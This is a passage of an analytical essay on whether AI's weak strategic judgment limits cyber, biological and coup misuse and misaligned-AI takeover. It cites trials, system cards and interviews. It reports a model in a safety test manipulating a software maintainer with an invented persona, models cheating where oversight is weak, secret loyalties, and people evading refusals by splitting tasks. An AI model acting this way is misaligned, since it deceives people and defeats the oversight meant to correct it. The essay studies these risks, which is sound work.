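In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary on the study of 832 banned accounts, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that the skill needed for a complete attack used to stop most attackers, but is becoming less of a barrier. The firm adds that the most capable attackers may avoid Anthropic's models because Anthropic can monitor their use. If so, the study undercounts people who combine skill with judgment.

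The invented figure of 1% could be wrong in either direction. Rage or delusion may make people who want mass harm worse planners than average. But legal work doesn't keep every able person out of crime. One extortionist that Anthropic investigated claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies while also extorting them.

Groups weaken the objection further, because a group needs only one good planner whom the others will follow. If each member has a 1% chance of being a good planner, a group of 20 has about an 18% chance of containing at least one. But large groups are hard to keep secret, since any member can go to the police. An AI that replaces most of the helpers reduces that risk for the planner.

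### When AI starts to give good advice

AI that does technical work helps people who already plan well. If it also gave good strategic advice, it would help people whose planning falls just short, and they usually outnumber the first group. Suppose judgment among the 10,000 people follows a bell curve, and good advice improves everyone's judgment by half a standard deviation, enough to lift an average person above 69% of the others. If AI does all the technical work, the number of people who can carry out an operation depends on how much judgment the operation requires.

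| Judgment required | Able to do it without advice | Able to do it with advice | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above average | 228 | 668 | about 3 times |
| 3 standard deviations above average | 13 or 14 | 62 | nearly 5 times |
| 4 standard deviations above average | 0.3 | 2.3 | about 7 times |

Advice enables the most additional people to carry out the easiest operations, but the percentage increase is largest for the hardest ones. The bell curve is an assumption, and it is least reliable at the extremes, where the most dangerous people would be.

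Real advice also wouldn't help everyone equally. Poor planners may not recognise good advice, or may not realise that they need any. The novice apparently never thought to ask whether he should give his résumé to an AI agent he was using for crime, though a model from 2026 would very likely have told him not to.

Experience might improve people's judgment even if AI's advice doesn't. Beginners on the forums still want to learn from other hackers, and AI lets them attempt more operations and see what goes wrong. But some forum members worry that relying on AI erodes people's skills. If hackers learn to judge technical work by doing it themselves, those who start with AI agents may be worse supervisors than the generation before them.

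Asking for strategic advice can also reveal an operator's intent. An attacker with a plan can present each technical job as an authorised test, but one who needs advice on profiting from stolen data has to reveal that aim. Help Net Security reports that the novice was rarely blocked, and mostly when he asked for this kind of advice, which Claude and Codex often correctly recognised an honest security tester wouldn't need. He eventually got suggestions anyway, including extortion and selling the data. In one of Talos's cases, a model refused to help, and the operator switched to one without safeguards, which did the work.

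## Does the argument hold for biological weapons and for seizing power?

An AI can do nearly all the technical work of a cyberattack because that work happens on computers. A biological weapon also requires laboratory work, which a language model can describe but can't do. Seizing a country requires soldiers and officials who follow orders. A person with good judgment and an AI with good technical skills might still fail at both, so the argument about hacking may not apply to either.

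### What a malicious person can bring to biology

A baker who opens a shop in a new town has to decide what to sell and to whom. When the bread comes out flat, the baker has to work out whether the flour, the oven or the recipe caused it. The baker also has to feel when the dough is ready, a skill that takes months of practice and is hard to learn from cookbooks.

A biological weapons programme needs the same three abilities. *Strategic choices* include what an attack is for and whom it should harm. *Scientific judgment* means telling promising approaches from hopeless ones and working out why an experiment failed. *Hands-on skill* is the ability to do the laboratory work.

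Almost any malicious person can make the strategic choices, well or badly, because they follow from the person's own aims. Scientific judgment takes years of training in roughly the right field. Hands-on skill takes practice and isn't really a matter of judgment. Anyone with the right instrument can check whether cells in a dish are alive, but an AI can't grow the cells a thousand times overnight the way it can rerun a program.

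The hypothetical operation with 40 technical steps and 5 judgment calls succeeded about 40% of the time when an AI did the technical steps and a person made the judgment calls. Suppose it also includes 10 laboratory tasks that the operator must do by hand. A beginner who gets each task right 70% of the time will complete all ten about 3% of the time, which cuts the operation's chance of success to about 1%. With a trained scientist who gets each task right 95% of the time, the operation would succeed about 24% of the time. The AI makes both people 45 times as likely to succeed as they would be alone, but the beginner's chance alone was almost zero.

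### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

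The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks simulated the work of producing a virus, though nobody handled a dangerous one. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Participants had to work out which materials they needed and pick them from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

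Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the work, compared with five people without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results were more favorable to AI. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and that difference was significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

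After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so the true effect could be anything from a slight decrease in the chance of success to a substantial increase.

The researchers had chosen the goal and divided it into tasks, so the participants already had much of the strategy. They lacked scientific judgment and hands-on skill. The trial therefore comes close to testing an AI paired with someone who knows what they want and little else, and such pairs nearly always failed.

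Some of the trouble came from advice that the novices couldn't assess. On one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the group without AI, but its requests were correct about as often. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users came to rate its help lower, while people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a beginner can copy a hand movement more easily from a video than from a written description.

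But the trial could have found no significant difference even if AI helped substantially. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Only nine people succeeded in total, which left roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result on the core tasks is compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

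The trial also included no experts, who can recognise a bad answer and know what to ask next. It used models from mid-2025, several generations ago, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. In other ways the trial was easier than real life. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything suspicious, combine the tasks into one project, or hide what they were doing.

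### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Aum Shinrikyo had money, buildings and trained scientists but still failed to make a biological weapon. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons. It tried to spread biological agents several times from 1990 onwards, and as far as anyone knows it made nobody ill.

In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek looks for the reasons in interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the research, which the Center for a New American Security published as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011).

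The cult had some relevant knowledge. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. But the cult mostly worked with bacteria, which the programme's head had little practice handling. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that this work takes "a hands-on feel". He thought trained people could get further with written instructions in chemistry than in biology, and the cult's chemical attacks killed people.

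The management was at least as bad. The cult tested one of its products on mice, which showed no ill effects, and released large amounts of it anyway. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected an imminent raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It started again in 1992, apparently on a whim of its leader, Shoko Asahara. Members also looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. The scientists slept little, ate poorly and regularly took LSD.

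So the cult lacked technique, hands-on skill and sensible management. Bleek considers its failure overdetermined, meaning that if it had solved any one of these problems, several others would still have stopped it.

An AI from 2026 might have corrected some of Aum's scientific errors, but that would have helped only if the cult had acted on the advice. It had already checked one question with tests on mice and ignored the clear result. Aum is therefore a good example of an operator whose judgment was too poor for the operation, at least in biology. That poor judgment protected the intended victims, and even a capable AI could have changed that only by persuading Asahara to listen.

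Bleek warns that other groups may be less inept. Aum's failures also had no consequences for years, and the cult kept trying different weapons until one worked. Nobody noticed the 1990 attacks, and when neighbours complained about a foul smell in 1993, the police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

States with far better management have also struggled. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that these programmes seldom lack information. Her article *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) used the American and Soviet programmes to show that having both information and expertise doesn't guarantee success.

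In one Soviet case, scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff couldn't fill the gaps in the instructions until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*.

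She calls what the instructions left out *tacit knowledge*, the skills and habits that people can't put fully into words. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not realise that they do something a particular way or that it matters. Some is spread across a team, so it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. Secret programmes are bad at building up tacit knowledge, because keeping people apart to avoid detection also stops them from learning from one another.

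The Soviet factory had better guidance than a chatbot offers, because the product's designers had written its instructions. If a state's own trained staff couldn't follow those, an AI's instructions probably won't turn an outsider into a weapons scientist. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that people without the relevant background can't tell whether the AI's guidance is right, and many of the novices in the trial seem to have had this problem.

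We can't be sure from her history what AI will do, though. Unlike a set of instructions, an AI can answer questions and respond to a description or photograph of what went wrong, as the visiting scientists presumably did. (Two-fifths of the AI users in Hong and colleagues' trial never uploaded a picture.) An AI that worked with every member of a team might also preserve some of what the team had learned, if people told it. And although the need for tacit knowledge slowed the Soviet programme by years, the factory did eventually succeed. A government might accept a delay that would be too long for a hunted group.

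### Anthropic's reasons for ruling out novel weapons

Anthropic assesses its most capable models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns known weapons and people with basic scientific training. Anthropic thinks its recent top models may have crossed it, and applies extra safeguards to them. The second concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic judged that four models released or announced in 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2) had not crossed it.

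Weak judgment is a large part of the explanation. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a safety document published in April, gives the reason as the model's limits in "open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment, and hypothesis triage" (deciding which ideas deserve testing). More than a dozen outside experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. They found it excellent at combining research from several fields, but it preferred complicated plans to simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as facts, and developed users' bad ideas instead of challenging them.

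In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic similarly says that the model rarely has original ideas, reassures users about real obstacles, and overlooks how errors build up over a long project. In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 as about the earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

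"Strategic judgment" in these documents mostly means judgment about research, such as which of five approaches might work. The experts who reviewed Mythos 5.1 thought it very strong at the parts of planning that involve little science, including logistics. A malicious person who knows only whom to attack therefore adds little that the model lacks. In hacking, an operator who knows what matters to the victim can make up for the AI's poor judgment, but in biology the operator would need to be a scientist to do so.

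### Would an expert remove that reason?

The argument mostly holds. In the April tests, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe, and all of their plans had critical flaws. Experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. In September, Anthropic noted that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them forward.

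Anthropic judged in April that the model would give little help to attackers who couldn't already develop such weapons, but it was uncertain how much the model would speed up those who could. Anthropic called its decision on the later Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" and thought that model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

The threshold changed over the summer, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) notes. In April, a model crossed it if it could significantly help attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. By September, a model had to be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Under the new wording, a model could greatly help a team that already has such a specialist and still fall below the threshold, because that team doesn't need a substitute.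 Anthropic didn't rely on the threshold alone, since it gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 broader biology safeguards than it gave weaker models.

The new wording makes sense if the main obstacle is a shortage of experts. But it concerns whether AI can replace an expert, while the argument about misuse depends on how much AI helps an expert who is already involved.

That help may be fairly modest. Biology experts gave both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4, which means the model saved them meaningful time. Nobody gave either model a 4. The expertise that lets someone correct the model's judgment also means they need less of its help. These scores are subjective and come from small panels. Only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, for example. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero.

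Several of the April reviewers found that the model helped them most in the areas they knew least about. One suspected that they were simply missing its mistakes there. If that reviewer is right, a specialist can supply scientific judgment only for the parts of a project in their own field, and a team would need several specialists to cover it all.

A doctorate in biology isn't necessarily enough. In another April trial, twelve biologists used Mythos Preview to write a plan for a difficult but published laboratory procedure. Their plans averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The model averaged 4.0 in five attempts by itself. The samples are too small to show that the biologists made the plans worse, but nothing suggests that they improved on the model's work.

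A more recent exercise makes the gap between specialists and other scientists look smaller. Anthropic paired each of five biologists with someone experienced in using AI and had each team design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best of the other three teams beat one specialist team on every measure. Most participants thought they couldn't have finished without the model. If the result carries over to weapons, an operator needs broad scientific training but not a rare speciality, and far more people have that training. Five teams are too few to establish that, and nobody tested the plans, so the graders may have missed flaws that would appear in a laboratory.

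In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. That doesn't establish that they wanted a weapon, because legitimate research on dangerous diseases can look much the same.

That resemblance makes experts hard to screen. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply to use Mythos, the same model with some safeguards relaxed. By design, most successful applicants will have the scientific judgment to use Mythos well, so the company has to rely on judging their intentions.

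For novel weapons, weak AI judgment protects people from the many who have only a motive. It protects them much less from a state or a well-funded group with its own scientists, which is held back more by laboratory work, organisation and its own restraint.

### Two meanings of misuse

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argues that people use the word "misuse" for two very different dangers. In the first, AI lets people who are now weak do enormous harm, without helping defenders as much. The usual example is a group like Aum Shinrikyo getting a weapon it couldn't have built by itself. In the second, people who already have power, such as a president or the head of an AI company, use AI to gain far more of it.

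These dangers call for different defences. Developers can hinder terrorists by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training data. These measures do much less to stop a chief executive who controls the training, or a government that takes over the model. Against such people, Shlegeris recommends security against insiders and enough openness about what AI companies are doing to make it hard for a small conspiracy to stay hidden. Shlegeris also worries that people justify work on preventing terrorism as if it addressed misuse in general.

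One reply is that refusals can also hinder the chief executive, who would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse in order to plot a takeover. The company can require several people to approve access to that version. This reply seems right for flagrant requests. But a government can also concentrate power through a long series of ordinary measures, such as watching its critics more closely, and a model may have no reason to refuse any one of them.

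The judgment gap also matters differently in the two cases. A terrorist group usually needs AI for technical skill it doesn't have. A president already has generals, lawyers and intelligence services, and has usually shown some talent for politics, but one who wants to rule illegally may lack people willing to help.

### When leaders need fewer people

In August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials, including the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power. But elite troops didn't storm the Russian parliament building, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

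Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this restraint by doing such people's work. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader alone, where the people they replaced might have refused an illegal order.
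- Someone involved in building AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would be hard to detect and which those systems might pass on to the ones they help to build.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at developing weapons, planning or hacking.

*AI-enabled coups* says that the most likely plotters are the leaders of top AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies are at risk. It is a summary by Forethought, the research institute that published the work.

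Replacing people with AI can help a coup leader even if the leader's strategy hasn't improved. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of going along. If they decide independently, all 20 will cooperate about 12% of the time. If AI takes over the work of 15 of them, the other five will all cooperate about 59% of the time.

Real commanders don't decide independently. Many wait to see who is winning, so a few early refusals or an early show of strength can sway the rest. AI systems would be even less independent, because copies of the same model will probably all obey an order or all refuse it, while a large group of officers will disagree. That could make AI a better safeguard than people if its developers have trained it to refuse illegal orders, but it removes the safeguard completely if they haven't.

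### Would AI with poor judgment be enough for a coup?

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields that include strategic planning. They therefore assume that the judgment gap has closed where it matters most. No one has carried out a coup using AI, so no case like the 2025 espionage campaign shows whether weaker AI would be enough.

A leader trying to seize power could supply the overall strategy, but the people whom AI would replace also use judgment. An officer ordered to secure a city has to decide which bridge to hold, whether the crowd is about to attack, and what to do when the radio fails. The opponents react, and the officer gets no second try. AI in 2026 seems badly suited to that work. Just as one hacker can't supervise a thousand targets, one leader can't make all those decisions either.

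Other jobs would be easier to hand over to AI. It can keep the payroll running or process permits when civil servants strike, because most of the results are easy to check. It can also read millions of private messages in search of opponents. Deciding who is really an opponent takes judgment, but a government willing to punish innocent people can tolerate many mistakes, just as a careless thief can make up for poorly chosen targets by robbing many people. Such a government may even benefit from people's fear of being falsely accused.

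AI with poor judgment therefore seems more useful for keeping power than for taking it. Coup leaders must make many decisions within hours that nobody can test in advance, whereas an established ruler can try a surveillance method in one province and correct it before using it everywhere. This makes a *self-coup*, in which an elected leader gradually escapes legal limits, a more plausible early danger than an AI-run assault on a capital.

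Leaders who try to seize power don't always have a good strategy, though. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law less than three hours later. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Obedient machines might have helped Yoon, but he had also announced his plan on television before his troops controlled the building, and it isn't clear that the plan would have succeeded even with them.

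A language model alone can't replace those soldiers, because holding a parliament building takes physical force. Armies use more and more drones, but people still maintain, supply and guard them. Until machines can do most of that work, AI can reduce the number of people whose help a leader needs, but it can't replace them all.

A leader would also come to depend on different people, such as the engineers who maintain the AI and the staff of its data centres. They could refuse too, but there are far fewer of them than soldiers and officials, so a leader would find it easier to choose, pay or threaten them. Courts, legislators and rival politicians may have capable AI of their own, which is why Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access widely. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties and rules against AI helping with coups.

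A government could also replace staff with AI before anyone plans a coup. It might automate its tax office to save money and its border patrols to save lives, both with the legislature's approval. A later leader who wanted to rule illegally would then need to persuade fewer people, even if the AI had no better judgment than today's.

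## Would a misaligned AI acting alone be held back by poor judgment?

A leader who uses AI to rule illegally still decides what to do with it. A misaligned AI acting alone has no person to make those decisions, so it would need all three properties Carlsmith describes: capability, planning and awareness. Even exploit_agent, which broke into websites with nobody watching, pursued an aim its operator had chosen.

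Poor judgment should therefore hold back a misaligned AI more than it holds back a criminal using the same model. Nobody who shares the AI's aim will check its plan for mistakes. The people who read its work want to stop it, so an error that a criminal would quietly correct could expose the AI. It also can't safely ask for advice, because it would have to explain its aim. A thief who fails at one company can try another, but developers who catch a model plotting against them can shut it down and retrain it.

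The number of decisions also matters. Gaining lasting power over people who resist would presumably take many more judgment calls than the five in the hypothetical operation. If it took 20, an AI that is right half the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right. The chance would be 12% for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 82% for one that is right 99% of the time. These figures exaggerate the obstacle because they assume that every decision is essential and that no mistake can be corrected. Even so, poor judgment that would hardly hinder a theft could plausibly prevent a takeover.

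### Does long-range planning pay?

An AI might gain little from strategy even if it were very good at strategizing. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. A bridge design or a computer program serves a short-term goal, because people can evaluate it on its own merits. A company's ten-year strategy serves a long-term goal, and nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it. This distinction is close to the one between checkable tasks and open-ended judgment.

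Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But that AI would be competing with people who had AI engineers, AI security tools and AI forecasters of their own. To take control, it would have to be far more effective than human planners who use short-term AI, and Barak and Edelman doubt that it would be.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the future is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model forecasts the next few days much better than a simple rule does, but further ahead its advantage shrinks until it does hardly better than the seasonal average. They expect much the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another, and think that past a certain point extra intelligence adds almost no foresight.

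Training an AI to plan far ahead runs into a related difficulty. If a plan has a 5% chance of hitting a dead end at each step, and the AI is rewarded only for reaching the end, fewer than 1% of attempts at a 100-step plan will earn a reward it can learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't go back a year and try a different decision.

Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. This evidence is weaker than the weather example because medical schools select for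 exam results and voters don't, so the scores may reflect how people get these jobs more than what makes them good at them. Barak and Edelman reply that companies already pay enough to hire cleverer chief executives if that would help. Even so, the scores cover only the range of human ability.

### The AI chief executive

To test their argument, Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI.

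An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this would increase the firm's market share. The human executive can follow the reasoning, watch the market share, and change course if it doesn't rise. To do better than this firm could, an AI chief executive would need strategies that no person could understand, like a chess program's queen sacrifice that only an enormous tree of possible moves would explain. The directors would have to trust it, perhaps for years, without understanding the strategy or seeing any sign that it was working. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible directors would agree to this. They also see little evidence that such elaborate strategies work outside games.

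In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. But Barak and Edelman note that major tournaments for such teams seem to have died out, presumably because the person no longer added anything. Their case depends on business and politics being too unpredictable for the same thing to happen there. One reader of the essay also objected that Barak and Edelman have to rule out every strategy that could work, while an AI needs to find only one.

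But their argument is about how much an AI would gain from having better judgment than people, whereas the judgment gap exists because AI's judgment is worse. If the world is so unpredictable that a brilliant strategist barely outperforms a competent one, a misaligned AI loses little by being merely competent, and it could make up the difference with better engineering.

The same reasoning implies that malicious people with AI tools would be powerful. If a human executive with AI engineers can compete with an AI strategist, so can a dictator or a gang leader, who would lose very little by leaving strategy to humans. Barak and Edelman accept that people will use AI for warfare and manipulation and call these risks real, although their essay is about loss of control. They recommend more research on preventing attacks, for example with software that can be mathematically proven secure, partly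 because such defenses would work against malicious people as well as misaligned AIs.

By July 2026 Barak, who is at Harvard and OpenAI, thought AI could already carry out long plans. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning so long that a summary ran to 125 pages. The planning is impressive, but mathematicians can check a proof, so by the standards of the 2022 essay the model was pursuing a short-term goal. It also had no opponent, and a failed line of argument only wasted time.

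Barak's optimism in 2026 rests largely on the way current models misbehave. A model may cheat at a task, or pursue it so eagerly that it breaks rules its user took for granted, but in Barak's view it generally doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated aim. Barak calls this "bounded misalignment". If Barak is right, today's models aren't trying to take power, so bad strategy isn't what stops them. Barak doesn't rule out that more capable models will try.

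### Technical superiority without political skill

Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI could become dangerous without learning politics. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes AIs that are extremely good at AI research, designing chips, building factories and operating robots. They could remake the economy while people understood less and less of what the AIs were doing. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns, when you wouldn't need to be good at handling Parliament.

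An AI doesn't start out with factories and robots, however. Somebody has to give it them or let it build them. Companies might well do so to make money, without any persuasion from the AI, and governments might do so to keep up with a rival. Their decisions would then supply part of the strategy that the AI lacked, even though none of them wanted the result.

Greenblatt's argument also depends on AI being able to do the research without good judgment. Much of AI research can be checked, but Greenblatt thinks the hardest part to check is decisions about very large experiments, where a company gets only a few tries. AIs can partly avoid this problem by working with smaller models, which allow more attempts. It might be harder to practise building a new kind of factory on a small scale.

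Patel doubted that technical skill would carry over to other fields, and said a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that a good generalist with time to prepare would do fairly well, because most fields are shallower than they look. Greenblatt compared this to how AIs learn a large program. In an hour, an AI might understand it as well as a person would after a few weeks, but not as well as someone who had worked on it for two years. A few weeks' understanding may be enough to run a warehouse, but probably not to outmanoeuvre people who have spent their careers in government.

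Even if Patel is right, AI may not stay excellent at engineering but poor at politics for long. Greenblatt's middle estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research in about 2031 and outdo people at every job by about 2033. But if he saw AI research become fully automated, he would expect AI to outdo people at every job within about a year.

### A poor strategist that builds a better one

Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, gives an evolutionary reason to expect AI's judgment to lag behind its engineering. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) Natural selection improved human strategy over hundreds of thousands of years because bad decisions got people killed. It did much less for engineering, because once somebody had invented a spear, everybody else could copy it. A prehistoric person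 with the talent to design an airliner would have gained almost nothing from it. Lee suspects that people are bad at engineering, just as they are bad at adding large numbers in their heads, and haven't noticed because every other animal is worse. AI developers, by contrast, can test a model's engineering today but would have to wait years to see whether its strategic decisions paid off.

Seth Herd, replying to Lee, agreed that AI lacks people's evolved sense of danger but doubted that people learn wisdom mainly by waiting to see how their own decisions turn out. Herd argued that they learn mostly from other people's successes and failures, which an AI can study too, and faster. Lee answered that people pass on a biased sample of stories, preferring those that are surprising or confirm what they already believe. Lee guessed that someone unwise who studied such stories for decades might become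 one standard deviation wiser, but not much more. AIs have read more history than any person, and their judgment is still poor, which fits Lee's view better than Herd's.

Lee thinks poor strategy would make an AI with the wrong aims easier for people to control. But Lee finds this only somewhat reassuring, because the AI might build a second one that was a much better strategist and, lacking wisdom, might give it bad aims by mistake.

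This route assumes that an AI with poor judgment can train another to have good judgment. Like human developers, it would have no reliable way to score strategic decisions, and it would be a worse judge of them than people are. Greenblatt suggests training AIs in many different simulated situations where they have limited resources, must learn quickly and face consequences for their mistakes. If the skill carries over to real life, much of the work of building a strategist becomes checkable, and AI would be good at that work. Patel objects that nobody can fit a trade negotiation or a year of running a business into a simulation, so the AI doing the training might not know whether it had succeeded.

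The new AI might also not share the aims of the AI that built it. A misaligned AI with good judgment might refuse to build a smarter successor because it could lose control of it, which is also why many people want to slow AI development now. One with poor judgment might build the successor anyway and lose control, which would be a failure for the first AI but wouldn't make anyone else safer.

### Getting judgment from people

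An AI doesn't have to do everything itself. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay about which AI abilities could endanger humanity, points out that an AI that can't solve a Rubik's Cube by hand can pay or persuade somebody who can. An AI with poor judgment might similarly hire a political consultant. This would be the reverse of misuse, because a person would be supplying judgment to serve the AI's aim.

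A misaligned AI could hire people for their judgment, but this would work less well than criminals using AI for technical work. A criminal already has the aim and can judge every step by it. A consultant who learned that an AI wanted to take over the country would probably call the police, and one who didn't know would be advising on a different problem. The spies of 2025 got round Claude's objections by splitting their work into pieces that looked harmless, but strategy is hard to split because the decisions have to fit together. The AI would also need money to pay a consultant and enough judgment to recognise a good one.

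People who knew and shared the AI's goals would be much more useful to it. They could correct its plans as a human operator would, so its poor judgment would no longer protect anyone. The group would be one of Ngo's misaligned coalitions, with the AI in charge.

There is some evidence that models try to influence people. Anthropic has published case studies of models that pursued their own motivation against a user's instructions, including by steering a human coworker. Greenblatt described a more ambitious attempt in the August interview. While the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos on a hacking exercise, the model apparently decided that getting a harmful change into a piece of public software would help. The volunteer who maintained the software saw what the change would do and refused it. The model then invented a second person to argue for the change, and the volunteer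 refused again.

The model never found what would have convinced the volunteer, and seems to have tried much the same approach twice. One failure doesn't prove that models can't manipulate people, especially people who aren't looking for malicious software. But tricking a volunteer into a single approval is easier than getting years of good strategic advice from someone who would be horrified to learn its purpose.

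### Losing control without a plan

Poor judgment could also be part of the danger. In the interview, Greenblatt describes how people might lose control of AI through careless work, which he calls a "slopularity". In this scenario, AI companies gradually hand over their research to AIs that excel at work that can be checked, such as making a model faster or raising its test scores. The AIs are much worse at the subtle work of making sure the next model is honest and safe, and they tend to present poor work as good. Each model helps to build the next, and people understand less of the process each time.

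Developers would notice some of the cheating and train the models not to do it. Patel asked why that wouldn't teach them to be honest, as punishing children usually does. Greenblatt answered that children are born with social instincts, and that the result depends on how much cheating people miss.

Suppose training adds one point for each act of cheating that people miss and subtracts one for each that they catch. Where people catch 90% of cheating, a model loses 0.8 points on average each time it cheats, so it learns to stop. On work that people can barely follow, they might catch only 10%, and the model would gain 0.8 points on average. It might still learn to be honest everywhere, or it might learn to be honest only where people can check.

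Flaws can pass from one model to the next in ways that are hard to trace. Greenblatt recounts that Google DeepMind found its models sounded depressed and constantly called themselves failures. The cause was training data from earlier models. The company removed every example that sounded depressed, but a model trained on the rest still sounded depressed.

Greenblatt thinks this process could end with AIs seizing control of whatever decides their scores. That step would take planning, but in Greenblatt's scenario the AIs are far more capable than people by then, so the judgment gap has closed. Poor AI judgment in the years before doesn't prevent the outcome, because nobody needs a strategy in those years as long as companies keep handing over work faster than they learn to check it.

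Patel found it easier to picture fraud, bankruptcies and sudden crashes than an AI takeover, and expected people to step in after the first disaster that killed a thousand people. Greenblatt replied that incidents might become rarer as they became worse, which would make it tempting to carry on, particularly if the United States and China were racing. He put the chance of a takeover by any route by 2040 at about 35% to 40%. Patel ended the conversation more worried about cheating than before, but still unconvinced that a takeover was likely.

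Barak's essay of July 2026 goes further and describes a disaster with no single cause. In one version, job losses turn the public against AI, terrorists use it in an attack, and governments restrict the best models to secret work. Two rival powers then race in secret until one thinks it has a brief advantage and strikes. Barak compares this to the First World War, which none of the countries involved had meant to turn into four years of global fighting. He guesses that if AI does lead to catastrophe, it will happen in some such way. Better judgment, from people or AIs, might help prevent it.

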